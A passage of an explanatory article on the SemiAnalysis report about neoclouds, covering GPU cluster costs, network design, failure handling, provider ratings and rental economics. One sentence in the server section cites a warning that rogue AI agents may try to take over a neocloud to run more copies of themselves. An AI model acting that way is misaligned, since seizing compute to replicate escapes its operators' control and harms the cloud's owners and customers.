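# The SemiAnalysis report "AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy" and the economics of renting out GPUs

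## The report and the companies it describes

A neocloud is a cloud company whose main business is renting out GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing behind modern AI. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (2024), by Dylan Patel and Daniel Nishball, is a guide to building, running and financing such a company. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry and the data centres that use its products, published it in its newsletter on 3 October 2024. Patel founded the firm. Nishball is its director of research and, according to SemiAnalysis' profile page *Dan Nishball*, works on networking and neocloud economics.

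The guide has two parts. The first, which is free, takes a would-be founder from the bill of materials (the itemised and priced list of everything a cluster needs) through installation and testing to daily repairs. The second is for paying subscribers, and its headings cover demand, contract types, price trends, capital cost, the cost of capital, operating cost, returns, time to market and future prices. Patel and Nishball wrote the second part mainly for investors and business strategists, though they want everyone who manages, works for, rents from or invests in a neocloud to know the first part too. A reader without a subscription learns a great deal about what the hardware costs but very little about whether it earns the money back. The public introduction includes one finding from the second part, that rents for GPUs without a long commitment had dropped noticeably within the month before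 publication.

### Clusters, renters and GPU-hours

The figures in the report are for the H100, an AI chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation, the one before Blackwell. Each server holds eight H100s. A cluster connects such servers with a network fast enough for GPUs in different machines to work on a single job, which is necessary when eight chips would take far too long to train a model. Most neocloud clusters in 2024 had 2,048 GPUs or fewer, and Patel and Nishball use one of 1,024 GPUs, or 128 servers, as their running example. Customers normally rent whole servers.

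The renters range from start-ups to large enterprises. They train models, process data and run finished models for their own users (inference). For some, renting GPUs is their largest expense. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) reports that several companies spent more than 80% of their first funding on GPUs. To buy a cluster of 1,024 GPUs instead, a company would need tens of millions of dollars, space and power in a data centre, and engineers to run it. It would also still own the chips when a better generation arrived.

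Rents and costs in this business are measured per GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. A server with eight GPUs supplies 192 GPU-hours a day. A cluster of 1,024 GPUs supplies about 737,000 in a 30-day month, so a ten-cent change in the hourly rent changes the owner's monthly income by about $74,000 if customers pay for every hour. They rarely do, and the share of available hours they pay for is called the cluster's utilisation.

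### Four classes of provider

Patel and Nishball sort the sellers of GPU time into four classes. Much of the comparison depends on the cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require on their money.

| Class | Members | Size in October 2024 | Cost of capital | Price to the renter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu | Very large general clouds | Lowest | Highest |
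| Neocloud giants | CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda, Nebius | The largest well above 100,000 H100 equivalents, counting planned capacity | Above the hyperscalers, usually below emerging neoclouds | Below the hyperscalers |
| Emerging neoclouds | A couple of dozen small firms | Mostly under 10,000 GPUs, or none running yet | Usually the highest | Below the hyperscalers |
| Brokers and marketplaces | Platforms and aggregators | Own no GPUs | Need little capital | The owner's price plus a cut, which the renter may not see |

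Hyperscalers charge the most, even though they can raise money most cheaply. Their customers already keep data and software with them, and the hyperscalers are used to high margins on ordinary cloud services. Half a year later, Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) found the same price ranking in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*. They attributed it to hyperscalers mainly serving enterprises, which trust them with security and rarely rent from emerging neoclouds. The classification leaves out Meta, xAI, ByteDance and Tesla because they did not sell AI cloud services, although they also had large stocks of GPUs in 2024.

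CoreWeave, by far the largest of the giants, began in 2017 as a cryptocurrency company. Nebius, based in Amsterdam, descends from the Dutch parent of the Russian search company Yandex. Patel and Nishball give most of their attention to the emerging neoclouds, which include many regional firms outside the United States and China whose customers want to keep their computing out of both countries for legal or privacy reasons.

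Brokers and marketplaces are either platforms, which help GPU owners set up and market their machines, or aggregators, which list many owners' machines in one place. Neither takes much risk on the rental price. Nvidia entered this business in 2025 with a marketplace called DGX Lepton, and SemiAnalysis reported that several of Nvidia's neocloud partners were upset.

Venture capital firms also set up clusters for the companies they invest in, which fall outside the four classes. Andromeda was one such cluster, and Andreessen Horowitz was planning another. A start-up could get 512 or 1,024 GPUs for a short period at well below the usual price, in exchange for equity.

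Other analysts classify these companies differently. Analysys Mason's *Neocloud GPU-as-a-service (GPUaaS) providers* includes Vast.ai and Vultr among its case studies but notes that Vast.ai is technically a marketplace and Vultr a traditional cloud. SemiAnalysis has also changed its own classification. It classed Oracle as a hyperscaler in 2024, but *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025) calls the company an "Investment Grade Neocloud".

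One of the report's main claims is that neoclouds were growing to more than a third of total GPU demand, but it is unclear which companies count as neoclouds. Patel and Nishball define a neocloud as a provider focused on GPU rental, yet they list the hyperscalers among those who serve "the AI Neocloud market". The claim makes sense only if it excludes the hyperscalers, since they alone buy a very large share of all GPUs. The public half of the report gives no date for reaching that share and no calculation behind it.

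SemiAnalysis writes that Microsoft was spending about $200 million a month with neoclouds, despite having its own teams to build and run data centres. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to Briefly's *Rent-a-GPU neoclouds need to adapt or die*, a news summary, and the investment firm Activant Capital puts CoreWeave's total revenue that year at $1.9 billion. Microsoft therefore spent an average of just under $100 million a month with CoreWeave. CoreWeave grew fast during the year, so the rate in October was probably higher, and Microsoft may have rented elsewhere too. The claim is plausible, but these figures account for only about half of the $200 million. Large technology companies did keep renting. Creative Strategies' *Neoclouds and the Three Business Models* lists a $9.7 billion contract between Microsoft and IREN, a former bitcoin miner, and one between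 Meta and Nebius worth up to $27 billion.

### Capital as the barrier to entry

Many small companies were able to enter a business that Amazon, Microsoft and Google already dominated. The 2024 report's explanation comes from an article published ten months earlier, *GPU Cloud Economics Explained*, in which Patel and Nishball (2023) first argue that renting out GPUs requires less software than running an ordinary cloud. An ordinary cloud has to offer databases, many kinds of storage and connections to other companies' services, and its customers want machines in every combination of processor and memory. Someone renting H100s to train a model needs little of this. The customer takes whole servers for a long period and brings its own programs, and the cloud can buy its storage system from a specialist vendor. As evidence that a cloud's own software matters little in AI, Patel and Nishball cite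 Amazon, which sells a model-training tool called SageMaker but used Nvidia's NeMo to train its own model, Titan.

Patel and Nishball estimated in 2023 that the capital cost of a GPU server was almost four times the cost of housing and powering it, while for an ordinary server the two costs were similar. The hyperscalers run data centres more efficiently than the landlords from whom a small GPU cloud rents space, but with GPUs that advantage applies only to the smaller part of the total cost. If neither software nor efficient data centres keep a newcomer out, the remaining obstacle is the money to buy the servers, and Patel and Nishball call capital "the only real barrier to entry".

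They allow one exception, a close relationship with Nvidia, which mattered a lot when H100s were scarce but less by the following spring. In May, Patel, Nishball and Goh (2024) wrote in *How Dell Is Beating Supermicro* that anyone who wanted a GPU server could order one from Dell or Supermicro and have it in the third quarter.

Events since have mostly supported the report's claim about entry. Burch and Margulies (2026), writing for Contrary Research, describe a wave of small newcomers that includes the shoemaker Allbirds and a whiskey importer, both of which presumably had little cloud software. But they also find that a newcomer can't get financing without a signed customer. This suggests that capital is not the only barrier to entry, since a company must persuade a customer to commit before it can buy servers.

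The consultancy McKinsey accepts the premise but worries about its consequences. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* describes renting out bare servers as "inherently commoditized", with little except price to distinguish one seller from another. Investors are betting that neoclouds will move on to selling software for training and running models. According to the 2023 argument, neoclouds could enter the market without doing this work.

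### The ClusterMAX ratings

SemiAnalysis' later work gives the best reason to doubt that funded GPU clouds are interchangeable. In March 2025 the company began grading them from the renter's side in a rating system called ClusterMAX, using its own tests and customers' reports. The first edition rated 26 providers in five tiers: Platinum, Gold, Silver, Bronze and UnderPerform. Patel and colleagues rated only CoreWeave Platinum, as the only company other than a hyperscaler with experience of reliably running more than 10,000 H100s in one cluster. They thought the general standard was very low, with many emerging neoclouds lacking even basic security certificates.

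The second edition, *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), followed in November. It rated 84 providers on ten criteria, including security, reliability, networking and price, after tests of about five days and interviews with more than 140 users. CoreWeave was again the only provider rated Platinum. Nebius, Oracle, Microsoft's Azure, Crusoe and a newcomer, Fluidstack, were rated Gold, and Google, Amazon, Together AI and Lambda were rated Silver. Only 37 of the 84 got a medal. A provider's class in the 2024 report was a poor guide to its grade, since Lambda, one of the four giants in that report, finished below Fluidstack and level with Amazon.

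Some of the tests were very simple. Installing PyTorch, a standard programming library for AI, took about 3.2 seconds on the best clouds, 8.5 seconds at the median and 41.2 seconds on one cloud in the Bronze tier. Nanos and colleagues treat a slow install as a sign of badly configured networks or disks. They acknowledge that they cannot measure reliability over time in five days.

In their April 2026 follow-up, Nanos and colleagues added the cost of storage, support, time lost to breakdowns and engineers' hours to the bare GPU price. At the same GPU price, a large training job cost roughly 5–15% less in total on a Gold provider than on a Silver one. The gap almost disappeared for inference on single servers, where other machines can take over from a failed one. The estimate comes from SemiAnalysis' own calculator and depends on its assumptions about failures and repairs, but it suggests that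 competent providers can charge a premium in some parts of the market and very little in others. The 2023 argument about entry still holds, but it does not follow that every entrant can charge the same rent.

The ratings also changed what providers did, at least in the weeks before a test. After SemiAnalysis sent out its criteria in August 2025, some clouds tried for the first time to install Slurm, the program most renters use to queue jobs, about a week before handing over a cluster for testing. Nanos and colleagues claim the ratings had a larger influence, noting that the top-rated providers had booked nearly $400 billion of future business since the first edition. Those bookings are weak evidence of influence, because the same companies had the size and funding to win such contracts without a high rating.

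### The spread of the word "neocloud"

The term "neocloud" was in use by 30 May 2024, when Patel and colleagues wrote of "over 15 AI Neoclouds" and included the term in their subtitle. Nanos and colleagues date it later, to October 2024, the month of the report. In *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2025), the data-centre company Equinix places the term in late 2024 and its wider use in 2025. It is uncertain whether SemiAnalysis coined the term. Nutanix's *The Rapid Rise and Future of Neoclouds* (2026) calls the origin "foggy", and Techstrong IT has used the word differently, for developer platforms such as Vercel and Netlify.

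The term "neocloud" spread after the report. By April 2025, Struta (2025) was explaining "AI neoclouds" to readers of S&P Global, and Forrester's *Introducing Neocloud And NeoPaaS* made them a formal market category, though a commentator in Verdict thought it "a relatively pointless term" for GPU rental companies. By October 2026, the term was common enough that Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were arguing about neoclouds in the press. In *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang clash over neocloud survival*, Liang (2026) reports Musk's warning that more than 200 of them could face large-scale failures or mergers, and Huang's reply that demand had exceeded expectations.

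Direct citations are better evidence of influence than shared vocabulary, which can spread in many ways. McKinsey uses SemiAnalysis' price data, and the Chinese brokerage Guosen Securities lists SemiAnalysis among its sources for a chart on how the "NeoCloud" arose.

### What SemiAnalysis sells

SemiAnalysis earns money from the market it writes about. It sells the *AI Cloud TCO Model*, a spreadsheet that calculates the returns on a cluster and the total cost of ownership (TCO), which combines capital and operating costs, per GPU-hour. The firm markets it to neocloud operators, investors, lenders (including those who lend against GPUs), and companies that rent GPUs. The model comes with analyst calls, and custom research is available. The firm also sells a GPU price index and data feed. The 2024 report advertises the cost model and a price tracker in its introduction. Later in the report,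 Patel and Nishball offer to help design clusters and negotiate with suppliers, which they say they have already done for neoclouds.

The first ClusterMAX article states that no client's payment depends on a particular rating or comment. That rules out the sale of grades, but SemiAnalysis is still grading the kind of companies it sells to. Its customers' interests differ, though. An operator would like to read that rents will hold, while a lender needs to know if they will not. In March 2025, Patel and colleagues told both that rents were falling and that it was a buyers' market. The advice on hardware calls for more caution, because when Patel and Nishball estimate the saving from reworking a supplier's quote, they are also advertising their help in reworking it.

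## What a 1,024-GPU cluster costs to build and takes to run

Patel and Nishball price their example cluster of 1,024 H100s both to Nvidia's reference design and with their own changes. Without storage, the reference design costs about $318,000 per server, or $40.7 million for all 128 servers, and their version costs $283,000 per server, or $36.2 million. Their changes cut the cost per GPU by 11%, from $39,750 to $35,375, which saves about ten cents per GPU-hour over five years of continuous rental.

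Most of the money goes on the servers, which cost $270,000 each in a standard quote and $256,400 after the changes. Networks, racks and everything else add $48,000 per server in the reference design and about $27,000 in the cheaper one. The changes therefore cut the cost of the servers by only 5%, but the cost of the rest by about 45%. Patel and Nishball had told renters in 2023 that networking was a tiny cost next to the GPUs, but for an owner it was large enough to provide much of the saving.

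Blackwell hardware costs more. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that the computing hardware for a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs costs $3.4 million, or about $47,000 per GPU (reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, 2025). Bernstein added $2.5 million per rack for physical infrastructure, which a neocloud doesn't have to buy if it rents space, power and cooling in someone else's data centre (colocation).

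### The server

A supplier's first quote usually includes a nearly top-of-the-range Intel processor, 2 TB of memory and two of Nvidia's BlueField-3 network processors. Patel and Nishball recommend a mid-range Intel processor, 1 TB of memory and no BlueField-3s, which saves $13,600 per server, or $1.74 million over the cluster. In training, the GPUs do nearly all the work, while the main processor starts programs and handles requests to the network and disks. Few customers ask about memory. Patel and Nishball rate AMD's processors higher for most other work, but prefer Intel here because AMD servers need more tuning before the GPUs communicate at full speed.

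Dropping the BlueField-3 is the most debatable of the three. The chip takes over network tasks from the main processor, which in an ordinary cloud frees processor cores for the owner to rent out. GPU customers barely use those cores, and Patel and Nishball point out that an extra 54-core processor would cost less than one BlueField-3. But some clouds also use these chips to keep customers' traffic separate. In March 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that only the most advanced operators did this, naming CoreWeave, Oracle, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Other clouds separated customers with settings on their network switches, because they lacked the skill to use the chips fully.

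For a newcomer, the two positions are compatible. A small cloud that can't program BlueField-3s gains little from buying 256 of them, and Patel and colleagues accept keeping customers apart on the switches if the cloud sets it up properly. The worst lapses SemiAnalysis reports were on InfiniBand, the Nvidia technology that usually connects GPUs in different servers. Keeping customers apart there depends on software keys, which BlueField-3s on the servers' other network would not have fixed. In tests in late 2025, faulty keys at FPT Smart Cloud in Vietnam let Nanos and colleagues see every other customer's connections, and they found the same fault at Ori, which has GPUs in London and Dallas.

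The advice suits a cloud that wants to serve large enterprises less well, because adding the chips later means refitting every server. Equipment makers still include them. Cisco's reference design for Nvidia's GB300 racks has a BlueField-3 for external traffic, and Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, has a BlueField-4. These companies profit from selling more parts, but concern about security has also grown. In *ClusterMAX 3.0*, Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warning that rogue AI agents may try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves.

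### Three networks

An H100 cluster has three separate networks. The frontend network is ordinary Ethernet and connects the servers to the internet, shared storage and the job scheduler. The backend network carries traffic between GPUs in different servers. Staff use a slow management network to reinstall operating systems and to monitor temperatures, fans and power.

Buyers can easily save money on the frontend and management networks. A standard quote gives each server 400 Gbit/s of frontend capacity, but Patel and Nishball think 200 is enough. They would also buy generic switches for both networks, and they see no reason to pay extra for Nvidia's management switches.

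They are much more reluctant to cut backend capacity. Each GPU has its own 400 Gbit/s network card, for a total of 3,200 Gbit/s per server. Some neoclouds had installed four cards per server instead of eight, and Google used eight connections at half the speed. Patel and Nishball think four cards may be better value for certain workloads, but most of a neocloud's target customers won't accept fewer than eight.

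### Wiring the backend

GPUs that train a model together must repeatedly combine their results, and they all send data at the same moment. Two layers of switches carry these bursts. Leaf switches connect to the servers, and spine switches connect the leaf switches to each other.

In a conventional data centre, every server in a rack plugs into one switch in that rack. If GPU servers were wired this way, eight streams of data from each server would enter the same leaf switch at once, and several would be likely to compete for the same link out. Nvidia's design, called a rail-optimised network, sends each stream to a different leaf switch. It divides the 128 servers into four pods, each with 32 servers (256 GPUs) and eight leaf switches. Within a pod, GPU 0 in every server connects to leaf 0, GPU 1 to leaf 1, and so on up to GPU 7. Two GPUs with the same number in the same pod are only one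 switch apart, so their traffic never reaches the spine. This is especially useful in a cloud, where one customer's traffic can slow down another's.

The cost of the backend depends heavily on its cables. An optical link needs a transceiver at each end to convert electrical signals to light and back. Transceivers are expensive, use power and often fail, usually because of the laser. Passive copper cables need no transceivers but work only over short distances, such as between a server and a switch in the same rack, which are at most three metres apart. Nvidia's design puts the leaf switches in one rack and the spine switches in another, so every link must be optical. Patel and Nishball compare three layouts that use copper for some of the links.

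| Layout | Links that use copper | Saving on backend cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-of-rack switches | Server to leaf | 34.8% | All eight streams from a server enter one leaf switch, which causes congestion |
| Spine rack between leaf racks | Leaf to spine | 24.9% | Thick, stiff cables can block airflow |
| Spine rack between leaf racks, with 2:1 oversubscription | Leaf to spine | 31.6% | Less capacity between pods, so the cloud must place customers carefully |

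Top-of-rack switches save the most but give up the separate leaf switch for each GPU. In Patel and Nishball's simulation, this network could reach full speed, but colliding streams made its throughput uneven. Moving the spine rack between the leaf racks shortens the distance between switches while keeping all of Nvidia's connections. Patel and Nishball had seen similar layouts in use and thought careful cabling solved the airflow problem. Thinner active copper cables would also help, but they had heard that Nvidia's version had a poor error rate.

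Oversubscription means giving the leaf-to-spine links less total capacity than the server-to-leaf links. Without it, 1,024 GPUs need 1,024 leaf-to-spine links, which take 16 spine switches with 64 links each. A 2:1 ratio halves this to 512 links and eight spine switches. This brings the saving to within about three percentage points of the top-of-rack layout's, while each GPU in a server still connects to a different leaf switch.

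The design relies on the assumption that no single copy of a model will span more than 256 GPUs in a cluster of this size. Splitting one copy across many GPUs creates the heaviest traffic, and if the copy fits in one pod, that traffic stays off the spine. Copies in different pods only need to combine their gradients (the adjustments each has calculated for the model), which takes less bandwidth. Meta went much further, with a ratio of 7:1 between pods on a cluster of about 24,000 H100s.

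Patel and Nishball give no measurements of how a 2:1 network performs with several customers on it. A customer would run into the reduced capacity if its model needed more than 256 GPUs per copy, and might if the cloud had scattered its servers over several pods. The assumption is also less safe than it was in 2024, because newer ways of spreading a model over many GPUs depend more on the network, as Nanos and colleagues report. If the assumption proves wrong, the owner can add spine switches fairly cheaply, since the leaf switches have free ports for them.

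### Why buy Nvidia's network?

Ethernet switches with Broadcom chips cost less than Nvidia's networking equipment, and Patel and Nishball think the switches give more performance for the total cost. Even so, they advise neoclouds to buy InfiniBand or Spectrum-X, Nvidia's own Ethernet line. Customers associate InfiniBand with the best performance and often assume that Ethernet is far slower. Patel and Nishball say this assumption is wrong, but that matching InfiniBand's performance on Ethernet takes time and good engineers at both the cloud and the customer. They also say many people in the industry believe Nvidia favours buyers of its network equipment when it allocates GPUs.

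This was advice about what would sell in 2024, and Ethernet has since become easier to sell. Some companies had already chosen Spectrum-X, Nvidia's Ethernet platform, over InfiniBand when SemiAnalysis published *100,000 H100 Clusters* that same year. Cisco's GB300 design uses Ethernet for both leaf and spine switches, and Nvidia itself promotes Spectrum-X for Vera Rubin. By 2026, Nanos and colleagues found that the better neoclouds delivered the expected speed on either InfiniBand or Ethernet with little setup, but users of EFA, Amazon's own network technology, reported spending weeks or months on tuning.

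### Storage and software

Shared storage is not included in the $283,000 per server and is the next largest expense after the network. Vendors usually recommend at least eight storage servers, which Patel and Nishball consider fast enough for almost anything a customer could run on 1,024 GPUs. They suggest starting with two petabytes and leaving room to expand, because more storage can be delivered quickly. Most of the cost is the licence for storage software from companies such as Weka or Vast. The storage belongs on the frontend network, which has spare capacity. On the backend network, storage traffic competes with the traffic of one GPU in each server and can delay the entire job.

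Suppliers will also try to sell Nvidia's cluster management software, at a list price of $4,500 per GPU per year. Patel and Nishball tell neoclouds to refuse it because most customers have their own tools, and they count this as another large saving. At list price, the software would cost $36,000 per server per year, more than the $35,000 gap between the two designs, so the comparison must leave the software out or assume a steep discount.

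Customers expect a scheduler that works from the start. Patel and Nishball estimate that 70% want Slurm, that 20% want Kubernetes, another system for running programs across many servers, and that most of the rest install their own. A customer who rents the whole cluster and spends two days installing Slurm pays for about 49,000 idle GPU-hours.

Missing drivers can waste most of an expensive network's bandwidth. When the drivers are installed, a GPU passes data directly to its network card and reaches 391 Gbit/s on a 400 Gbit/s link. Without them, the data goes through the server's main memory first, and the rate drops to 80 Gbit/s.

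### Testing, failures and spare servers

Faulty parts often fail early, so Patel and Nishball recommend a burn-in, in which the supplier runs the whole cluster at high temperature for three to four weeks before delivery. LINPACK, a standard supercomputer benchmark that suppliers often propose for this, is a poor test because it puts little load on the network or the GPUs' memory, both of which training uses heavily. Installation takes another two weeks and should be followed by another two or three days of testing, since dust on the ends of optical fibres can make links fail intermittently.

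Altogether this takes 37 to 45 days, during which 1,024 GPUs could have supplied roughly a million GPU-hours. An owner already paying interest on the equipment has reason to hurry, and most neoclouds in 2024 did not burn in their clusters before handing them over. Patel and Nishball cite the AI researcher Yi Tay, who found such clusters orders of magnitude less reliable. This is one customer's experience, not a controlled comparison, but the difference is large enough to make a few weeks of testing seem worthwhile.

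Even a top operator has a failure about once every seven days on 512 H100s. If failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, the example cluster has one every three and a half days. Restarting the server usually solves the problem. Sometimes staff have to clean or reconnect a cable, or return the server to the manufacturer.

Some faults are harder to notice. A GPU can produce wrong results without reporting an error, and Nvidia's most thorough diagnostic test misses about 5% of even the common cases. A training job can also hang for half an hour before its software stops it. Patel and Nishball suggest that clouds email the customer when a job's power use stays below 150 watts for four minutes. Some clouds were still far from this standard in late 2025. When Nanos and colleagues simulated a hardware failure at Ori, the system neither raised an alert nor replaced a server in 18 hours.

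A job can restart quickly if the cloud has a spare server already running. Patel and Nishball favour virtual machines partly because a cloud can easily start a new one on a spare, and Crusoe's took less than 90 seconds to start. They called Crusoe and Together AI the "gold standard" for software and praised both for burning in their clusters. Nanos and colleagues downgraded Crusoe to Bronze in September 2026.

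Experienced operators of large shared clusters told Nanos and colleagues that they keep 2–6% of their servers as spares. A cluster of 128 servers would need about three to eight, which at $283,000 each cost $0.8 million to $2.3 million, up to half of what the cheaper design saves. In October 2026, more than 11% of the GPUs in Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio had failed or were being kept as spares, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), which cites The Register and Meta.

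### Useful output per dollar

Nanos and colleagues' April 2026 article estimates what failures cost the renter. It measures goodput, the useful work that a customer gets out of a cluster. Most training jobs regularly save their progress in a checkpoint and restart from the latest one after a failure. If no spare is running, the GPU-hours lost to one failure are:

job size × (time to detect the failure + half the time between checkpoints + time to restart + time to replace the server)

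The formula uses half the time between checkpoints because a failure occurs, on average, midway between two of them. If a spare is running, the job does not wait for the replacement, and only the failed server's GPUs are idle during that wait.

A job that fills the 1,024-GPU cluster and saves a checkpoint every hour loses, on average, half an hour of work at each failure. Nanos and colleagues assume that a good provider takes 15 minutes to detect the failure and, with a spare server already running, 10 minutes to restart the job. Each failure therefore wastes about 940 GPU-hours. At their assumed rate of one failure per 25,000 GPU-hours, that is 3.8% of the cluster's time. For a weaker provider without running spares, they assume a failure every 15,000 GPU-hours, an hour to detect it, an hour to replace the server and 15 minutes to restart the job, which raises the loss to almost 19%.

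These failure rates are much higher than the 2024 report's one failure a week on 512 GPUs, which is one per 86,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, the good provider would lose only 1.1%. Newer chips can't be the whole explanation, because Nanos and colleagues also assume one failure per 25,000 GPU-hours for the H200, which is from the same Hopper generation as the H100. The formula is sound, but its results depend on estimates they based on their own tests and customer interviews, and they were still asking readers for real failure data.

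The article's largest example is a cluster of 5,184 Blackwell GPUs running one training job on 4,096 of them. The customer loses 6.14% of the cluster's output at a Gold provider, 10.53% at a hyperscaler and 20.91% at a Silver provider. However, Nanos and colleagues also assume different recovery software in each case. The Gold customer uses software that moves work to a spare server, while the Silver customer restarts from a checkpoint. Nearly half of the loss at the hyperscaler comes from an assumed 5% slowdown caused by Amazon's recovery software.

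SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator*, at its default settings for a cluster of the same size, shows a loss of 13.52% for both the Gold provider and the hyperscaler, and 28.35% for the Silver provider. The Gold provider's advantage over the hyperscaler therefore depends on the software, which is partly the customer's choice. Its advantage over the Silver provider is more robust, provided the assumed failure rates are right. The provider matters much less for small jobs, because one failure stops only a small part of the cluster. With 64-GPU jobs on a cluster of 2,048 GPUs, the losses range from 0.23% to 0.96%.

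Nebius is one of three companies whose services Nanos and colleagues averaged to create their Gold provider. In *Calculating the Total Cost of a GPU Cluster*, Nebius says that it commissioned SemiAnalysis to model three workloads and that it was the cheapest in all three. The workloads match those in the April article, but the free part of that article does not mention the commission. In a marketing article, *Why the Cheapest GPU Hour Is Costing You More*, Nebius dates the study to February 2026 and calls it "independent research". Jordan Nanos explained the calculator alongside a Nebius product manager in a May webinar, Nebius' *Calculating the total cost of a GPU cluster* (2026), and in September SemiAnalysis raised Nebius to its top rating.

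There is no evidence that Nebius paid for the April article or for the rating, and the published figures aren't obviously biased towards Nebius. At equal GPU prices, the commissioned study put Silver providers 4–8% above Nebius in cost, while the April article put them as much as 15% above the Gold average. Still, SemiAnalysis should have disclosed the commission in the free part of the article, where it compares Nebius' group of providers with their competitors.

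## What a GPU-hour costs and what it rents for

A neocloud has to pay for a server every month, whether or not anyone rents it. Its cost for each GPU-hour it sells is:

(monthly loan payment + monthly hosting cost) / (8 GPUs × 730 hours × utilisation)

In December 2023, Patel and Nishball put the capital cost of an H100 server at $7,025 a month and hosting, which covers space, power and cooling, at $1,871. They assumed a fairly poor data centre operator who had borrowed at 13%. The server's eight GPUs supply 5,840 GPU-hours in an average month of 730 hours if fully rented, so the two costs come to about $1.52 per GPU-hour.

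Even customers with the best deals were then paying around $2 an hour, and some desperate customers paid more than $3. Patel and Nishball called the returns "tremendous", but an owner charging $2 needed 76% utilisation to break even. They also warned that the model was simplified. Many of its assumptions did not match real colocation deals, and different assumptions could radically change the result. They kept their more realistic figures for paying subscribers.

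### A worked example

The following example does not come from SemiAnalysis. It applies the formula to the cheaper of the two 2024 designs, at $283,000 per server. It assumes that the owner borrows the full price at 13% and repays it monthly over five years, that the server then has no resale value, and that hosting costs the same as in 2023. The loan payment is about $6,440 a month, and hosting brings the total to about $8,310.

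| Case | Cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| Base case, full utilisation | $1.42 |
| 70% utilisation | $2.03 |
| 50% utilisation | $2.85 |
| Four-year life | $1.62 |
| Eight-year life | $1.13 |
| 8% interest | $1.30 |
| $318,000 server | $1.56 |

Each of the last four rows changes one assumption and keeps utilisation at 100%. The table includes an eight-year case because CoreWeave had tried to pitch eight-year lifecycles, which Patel and Nishball dismissed as "utter nonsense".

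Utilisation matters more than anything the owner can negotiate with a supplier. The cheaper design saves 14 cents per GPU-hour over Nvidia's reference design once interest is included, but a drop of nine percentage points in utilisation cancels that saving. Cutting the interest rate from 13% to 8% saves 12 cents per GPU-hour, while a drop in utilisation from 100% to 70% costs 61 cents.

The true cost is probably somewhat higher than the base case, because the example leaves out storage, spare servers and the weeks of installation and testing. But an owner who can still rent or sell the servers after five years will do better.

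### On-demand and term contracts

*The Great GPU Shortage*, an April 2026 article by SemiAnalysis, divides the rental market into three groups by length of commitment. The first covers on-demand rentals, spot rentals (usually cheaper capacity that the provider can take back) and contracts of less than three months. The second covers contracts of three months to about three years, and the third covers contracts of four or five years.

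An on-demand customer can leave at any time, so the owner bears the risk of falling rents and idle servers. Providers usually keep an on-demand price unchanged for a long time, then cut it if too many GPUs are idle or raise it when all of them are rented. Demand can therefore change a lot while the price stays the same, and SemiAnalysis considers utilisation the better indicator in this part of the market.

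With a term contract, the customer pays for every hour of an agreed period, typically with 25% in advance. The owner has full utilisation for that period, and the customer takes on the price risk, overpaying if market rents fall. If rents rise, the owner misses the gain. The price risk returns to the owner when the contract ends, so a one-year contract leaves four years of a five-year loan exposed to changes in market rents.

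Only the longest contracts cover most of a server's life. These are usually offtake contracts (also called take-or-pay), in which a customer promises to pay for capacity even if it goes unused. AI labs dominate this part of the market and often rent clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of the newer Blackwell GPUs.

Owners accept much lower rents in return for this security. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026) reports that CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million per megawatt a year, while the five-year contracts brought in $9.7 million to $18.7 million. This gap, a factor of two to four, is large, though differences in hardware and signing date probably account for some of it. In March 2025, Patel and colleagues expected rents to keep falling and advised owners to sign long contracts where they could, but noted that customers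 might prefer short ones.

### The Latent Space estimate

Within weeks of the 2024 report, the newsletter Latent Space published a much gloomier view of the business, Cheah's *$2 H100s*. Cheah estimated that an investor in a new H100 would lose money if the starting rent was below $1.65 an hour, and would beat the stock market if it was above $2.85. He assumed a cost of $50,000 per GPU, a five-year life, full utilisation and a rent that gradually fell by half.

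Cheah's $1.65 threshold is close to the $1.42 in the worked example mostly by coincidence. Cheah assumes a cost of $50,000 per GPU, which includes setup and maintenance but not electricity or cooling, while the cheaper SemiAnalysis design costs $35,375 per GPU. The higher cost raises the break-even rent, but Cheah's threshold includes no return on the money invested. A rent that starts at $1.65 and falls evenly to half over five years brings in about $54,000, enough to recover the $50,000 and pay for some electricity. The worked example includes 13% interest but assumes that the rent never falls. If the rent fell by half over five years, it would have to start at about $1.84 to repay the same loan on the $283,000 server.

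The falling rent is therefore the most useful part of Cheah's estimate. The simple formula gives the average rent an owner needs, but when rents are falling, the first customer has to pay well above that average.

Cheah advised readers not to buy new H100s, and traced the cheap rentals to start-ups that had signed contracts of three to five years in 2023. They had agreed to pay more than $4 an hour, often with at least half in advance, to get to the front of the queue. Many later finished training, or decided to adapt a free model such as Meta's Llama 3 instead of building their own. Having already spent the money, they resold their spare hours for whatever they could get. By August 2024, people willing to bid for a few days or weeks could find H100s for $1 to $2 an hour. The long contracts protected the owners of those GPUs, but the resold hours pushed down the rents other owners could charge.

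Cheah also runs Featherless AI, which rents GPUs to serve open models and benefits when GPUs are cheap to rent. The assumption of full utilisation, which Cheah calls unreasonable, makes the owner's returns look better, so it does not explain the gloomy result; the $50,000 figure explains more of it.

### Forecasting rents from newer chips

SemiAnalysis had expected falling rents since 2023, and in March 2025 Patel and colleagues published the method behind their forecasts. It starts from the idea that customers want computation and don't care which chip performs it. The calculation has four steps:

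1. Estimate how many AI chips of each type are in use, including future shipments.
2. Divide each type's total cost of ownership per hour by its output, which gives a cost per unit of training or per million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes).
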